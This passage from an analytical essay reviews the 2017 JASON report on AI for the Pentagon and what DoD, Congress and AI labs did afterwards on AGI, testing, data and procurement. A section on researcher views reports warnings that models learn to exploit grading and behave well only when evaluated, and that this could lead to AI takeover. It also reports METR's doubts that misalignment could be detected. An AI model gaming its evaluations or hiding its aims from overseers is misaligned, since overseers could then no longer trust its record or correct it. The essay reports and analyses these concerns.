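The report's appendices suggested more concern. In the statement of work, DoD attributed the worries in the 2015 open letter to "many leading AI researchers" and scientists from other fields. Stuart Russell, who had signed the letter, briefed JASON on "Prospects for General Intelligence".

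Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 and published the results after JASON's report, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They wrote to the 1,634 people who had presented papers at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 (about 21%) replied. They asked respondents to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes. The median probability was 5% for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and 20% for "extremely good".

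The researchers also described Russell's argument that if a machine's goal involves only some of the things it can affect, the machine will often push the others to extremes, and people may care about those other things. About 70% of those who answered thought this was at least a moderately important problem.

Anyone who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance can hardly consider the worry uninformed. But nearly four in five of the researchers did not reply, and those who worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. So although the survey is better evidence than JASON gave, it cannot show what most machine-learning researchers believed, let alone most computer scientists.

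Opinion did not move towards JASON's view. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents collectively gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2047, down from the earlier estimate of 2061.

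By November 2026 some prominent researchers were much more alarmed. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reported on a lecture event in Toronto where Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He feared that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of the 1986 paper on back-propagation, said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

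Sceptics have a better case than the one JASON made, because it does not depend on AI staying narrow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that even very capable systems would spread slowly through the economy and that people could limit what they were allowed to do. They reasoned that an AI would have to prove reliable in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones, so people would probably notice early if its aims conflicted badly with its users'.

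Christiano's worry applies to that last step. If a model has learned to look good whenever someone is grading it, a clean record in minor roles is weak evidence about what it would do with more power.

METR examined this problem in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had probably been low in July, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

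An AI system that is safe only because its abilities are limited may become unsafe as they grow. In September, before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial advance on checkable tasks but probably unable to fully automate AI research. Newsroom America reported that a later METR study found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if such gains compounded, a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year.

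The evidence for that acceleration is hard for outsiders to judge. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

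## What did JASON tell the Pentagon to do, and what did the Pentagon do?

JASON advised DoD to follow and fund the fastest-moving parts of AI, to make the technology dependable and to spend little on AGI. DoD later did much of what JASON recommended on data, computing and tools that help people work, but made less progress on expert staff and testing. In December 2025 Congress ordered DoD to plan for AGI, which JASON had considered a minor matter for defence. No direct evidence links these actions to the study.

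JASON addressed six recommendations to DoD's senior leaders:

1. Track the most dynamic areas of AI through "a knowledgeable cadre", and invest in them through 6.1 research. Deep learning is only one of these areas.
2. Support a discipline of AI engineering, with a particular focus on the "ilities".
3. Keep the AGI portfolio "modest", and give significant support to human augmentation, meaning AI that helps people do their work.
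4. Support the curation and labelling of DoD's own large data sets for research, and save operational data wherever possible.
5. Give researchers inside and outside DoD central access to labelled data and large GPU systems. The model was MOSIS, a service that lets research groups share the cost of making experimental chips.
6. Survey embedded devices, the small computers inside other equipment, for breakthrough uses of AI. If there are any, consider investing in special chips to run trained networks on them.

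### The last 20%

Chapter 7 contains much of JASON's practical reasoning about how the armed forces might use existing and near-term AI. JASON noted that a commercial product that meets 80% of a need may sell well, but many military systems have to meet the other 20% too. It dismissed the civilian worry about machines taking people's jobs, saying that DoD benefits if a machine takes over a soldier's job.

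The study's main example was automatic target recognition. Engineers used to build and measure a careful model of each target and code the data by hand. They also had to model harmless objects to predict which ones the system would confuse with targets. With machine learning, they can collect pictures of both and train a network on them. When an enemy fields a new vehicle, they add pictures of it and retrain. This helps only if the armed forces can update a weapon's software often, and they were used to occasional upgrades. JASON warned that most AI models need periodic retraining and that the acquisition process "must cope with this".

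Testing also has to change, because machine learning is statistical. Researchers usually set aside some examples, train on the rest and report accuracy on the ones they kept back. But perhaps none of the examples resemble the battlefield, and accuracy counts all errors equally even though some are much worse than others. A network that classifies 990 of 1,000 test pictures correctly is 99% accurate whether it mistook ten rocks or ten ambulances for tanks. JASON wanted DoD to write error rates into its requirements and to test systems "outside the boundary of expected behavior". It added that nobody can think of all the serious errors in advance, so operators may need changes quickly.

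JASON asked for both quick changes and thorough tests but did not explain how to reconcile them. The two are hard to combine because a retrained network can fail where it didn't before, so every update requires more testing.

### From Project Maven to the Super Intelligence Office

DoD launched Project Maven in April 2017, three months after JASON's report came out. Maven is a clear case of human augmentation, since it finds and identifies objects in images and video so that analysts can concentrate on anything unusual. Under its founding memorandum, the team had to organise a data-labelling effort, much as JASON had recommended. The data analysis company Palantir built Maven's successor, the Maven Smart System, which commanders now also use to direct operations.

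DoD created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018. JASON had not proposed such a centre, but the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had separately urged one. In 2022 DoD merged the JAIC with three other offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2024). The CDAO reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when DoD moved it under the research and engineering office. Some analysts feared that the move would give AI work less prominence, but a CDAO official told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had made the office faster.

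In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) explains that President Trump had ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and that the new name does not mark a technical milestone. The office removed all but its top two officials from its website, and Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was running the Maven Smart System.

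Auditors repeatedly found that these offices lacked clear plans or authority. In December 2018 the JAIC's director asked the research organisation RAND to assess how well DoD could acquire, test and sustain AI. RAND's *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* concluded that the JAIC had neither the authority nor the resources its job required. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that nine DoD strategies and plans for AI did not fully describe the resources, investments and risks involved, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the CDAO was late in producing both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out its strategy, which left other offices unsure of its role.

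### Research money and experts

DoD did invest in AI research. In September 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion over several years. It aimed to move beyond the machine learning of the time, which fits JASON's advice not to bet on deep learning alone, but not all the money was for basic (6.1) research.

It is less clear whether the Pentagon built the cadre of experts that JASON recommended. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that DoD had put billions of dollars into AI but could not fully identify which employees worked on it or which jobs needed AI skills, so it could not forecast how many such people it would need. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy that required every part of the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, to use special hiring and pay powers and to submit a plan for AI talent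 within 60 days (Department of War, 2026).

DoD has also merged two of its sources of outside advice, the Defense Innovation Board and the 70-year-old Defense Science Board. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) noted that the merger came just after research cuts that could hinder the new board's work.

### Data, computing and chips

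A May 2021 memorandum had already required the armed services to catalogue their data. In the 2026 strategy, Hegseth gave them 30 days to hand over their current catalogues, and anyone who refused a CDAO request for data had to justify the refusal within seven days. The order suggests that sharing was still difficult. It also has a different purpose from JASON's recommendation, which was to provide data for research, including research outside DoD. Hegseth opened the data to users with security clearances, which many university scientists lack.

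The measures on shared computing also mainly serve DoD's own staff. Hegseth promised "substantial resources" for computing but gave no figure. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress created a task force to make shared AI test environments, or "sandboxes", easier to find and use, according to ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*.

JASON was interested in special chips because progress in the chip industry had slowed. Each new generation of chips had once brought about 180% more calculations for the same energy, but JASON now expected only about 20%. Further gains would have to come from better chip designs and smaller networks. Researchers had already shrunk AlexNet, an image-recognition network, from 240 megabytes to 470 kilobytes without losing accuracy. JASON expected ordinary GPUs to catch up with special chips for training networks but not entirely for running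 trained ones, which is what a drone or a sensor has to do.

DoD does not appear to have published the survey of embedded devices that JASON wanted. The 2026 strategy mentions the subject only in a promise to expand computing "from datacenters to the edge", meaning to equipment in the field.

### Engineering and testing

DoD's nearest equivalent to a discipline of AI engineering is its Responsible AI programme. The programme covers ethics and law as well as reliability, so it is an imperfect measure of progress on the "ilities". DoD adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and produced a plan with 64 tasks in 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit from October 2026, examined the results. DoD counted 378 uses of AI at the time.

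According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), GAO found that 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete in April 2026. The CDAO had filled three of its ten Responsible AI posts and was unlikely to fill the others during its reorganisation. The programme's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of DoD told GAO that during this gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. DoD accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

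The office that tests major weapons also shrank. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, though staffing later partly recovered.

In the January 2026 strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted DoD to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he listed "test and evaluation" among the "blockers" that officials should remove. A new board can waive any requirement that is not set in law.

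JASON had asked for part of this. Hegseth ordered modular systems whose components DoD can replace at commercial speed, which would solve the upgrade problem in Chapter 7. Newer models may also be more reliable than the ones they replace. But 30 days is little time to look for unexpected weaknesses in a general-purpose model, and JASON had asked for more testing of AI than of ordinary software.

Congress, by contrast, has pushed for more oversight. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act required DoD to assess its major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. A bipartisan Senate bill would go further, requiring companies with AI contracts of $100 million or more to tell DoD about security incidents within 72 hours and about worrying model behaviour within seven days, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan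 Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

### Human augmentation

JASON called human augmentation a key application for DoD and "closer to real implementation than AGI". DoD has followed this half of the third recommendation on a large scale. In July 2025 the CDAO awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). It also opened GenAI.mil, a website intended to give about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. The site first offered Google's Gemini, and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

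The benefits of a good model seem to depend on the surrounding software, though the evidence here is one person's impression. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's estimate that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, where users could not build agents or connect a model to their email.

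GenAI.mil is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the 2026 strategy. Another, Enterprise Agents, automates office work. Three concern combat: Swarm Forge tests new ways of fighting with and against AI, Agent Network develops AI agents for planning and managing battles, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours, and Project Grant is about deterrence. The unclassified strategy does not mention AGI.

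JASON had presented augmentation and AGI as alternatives and told DoD to favour augmentation. The most widely useful assistants turned out to be general-purpose language models, which also revived the debate about AGI.

### Congress and AGI

Congress later took AGI more seriously than JASON had. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. That December Congress created a similar body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, in the fiscal 2026 defence act. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, including this one.

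AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text. The deputy secretary of defense leads the committee jointly with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and its other members include the armed services' second-ranking officers. Congress gave it these main duties:

- write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI
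- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and plan defences against its use
- draw up a strategy for adopting advanced AI that covers human decision-making and the ability to override the system

Congress told Hegseth to set up the committee by April 1, 2026 and required it to meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings by January 31, 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The arrangement ends on December 31, 2027.

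Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (March 2026) called the committee "nascent" and reported that Senator Jim Banks wanted it to study China's AI security and how someone might sabotage advanced models. If DoD met the deadline, the committee should have met at least twice by December, but DoD does not seem to have announced any meeting, so the committee's report will be the first real evidence of what it has done.

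Members of Congress have proposed further steps. With Honor, a group that supports veterans in politics, lists proposals for the next defence act in *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026). These include adding China's progress towards AGI to DoD's annual report on the Chinese military and making DoD's AI chief responsible for addressing threats from AGI.

None of this strictly contradicts JASON's recommendation, which was about research funding. Section 1535 requires DoD to plan for AGI, not to build it. But that requirement is hard to reconcile with JASON's finding that AGI was "at most a small part of AI's relevance to the DoD mission".

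### Was the advice on AGI a mistake?

JASON was probably right that DoD should not spend heavily on AGI research. In 2017 that money would mostly have gone to people who called their work AGI, but the general-purpose models of the 2020s came from deep learning, which JASON had told DoD to fund in its first recommendation.

DoD could not have matched the private sector's spending on AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) cites an estimate that industry invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024. DoD's four contracts of July 2025 were worth up to $800 million in total, or about 0.3% of that. JASON had anticipated this gap. It observed that much of the cutting-edge research could be done only by large organisations, and it wanted DoD to be a "smart buyer".

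When DoD buys AI models, the seller can set conditions. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. DoD insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes". It labelled the company a supply chain risk and began removing Claude from classified systems, and the dispute is now in court. In May 2026 DoD reached agreements with eight other companies to put their technology on classified networks. A larger AGI research budget would probably not have prevented the dispute, unless it had been large enough for DoD to train a leading model itself.

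Better tracking of progress toward AGI would have mattered more. JASON advised modest spending because AGI was "not currently" advancing rapidly, so DoD needed to notice when that changed. GPT-3 was a strong hint in 2020 that it had. DoD signed its contracts with the leading AI companies five years later, and Congress created the steering committee a few months after that. If DoD had noticed earlier, it could have started sooner on tests for general-purpose models and on secure computers to run them.

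The Pentagon could also have avoided relying on a single supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", because the leading company can change from month to month. Michael was defending the Pentagon's side of its dispute with Anthropic, but his point holds regardless of who was right about the contract.

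An expert cadre might still have failed to foresee GPT-3. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 expected it to be decades before machines outperformed people at every task, and DoD would have recruited from the same field. JASON's categories could also have misled the cadre, since anyone assigned to watch AGI research would have been following the wrong work. But the cadre would only have needed to recognise GPT-3's importance once OpenAI had published the results.

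DoD's slow progress on testing is the more serious failure. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make models more capable, but much less reason to find out how those models behave under enemy attack or with classified data. DoD could usefully have funded that research without knowing whether AGI was near.

### Did the study influence DoD?

The sequence of events is weak evidence that JASON's study influenced DoD. DoD had made AI central to its Third Offset Strategy before it commissioned the study, and JASON was one of several groups giving it similar advice. Data labelling and shared computing were also obvious needs for any large organisation that wanted to use deep learning in 2017.

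A budget request or decision memorandum that cited the study would be better evidence, but none has come to light. Neither the 2026 strategy nor section 1535 mentions JASON. The study may have shaped decisions on basic (6.1) research, which was its subject, but DoD has not published an account of how it used the advice.
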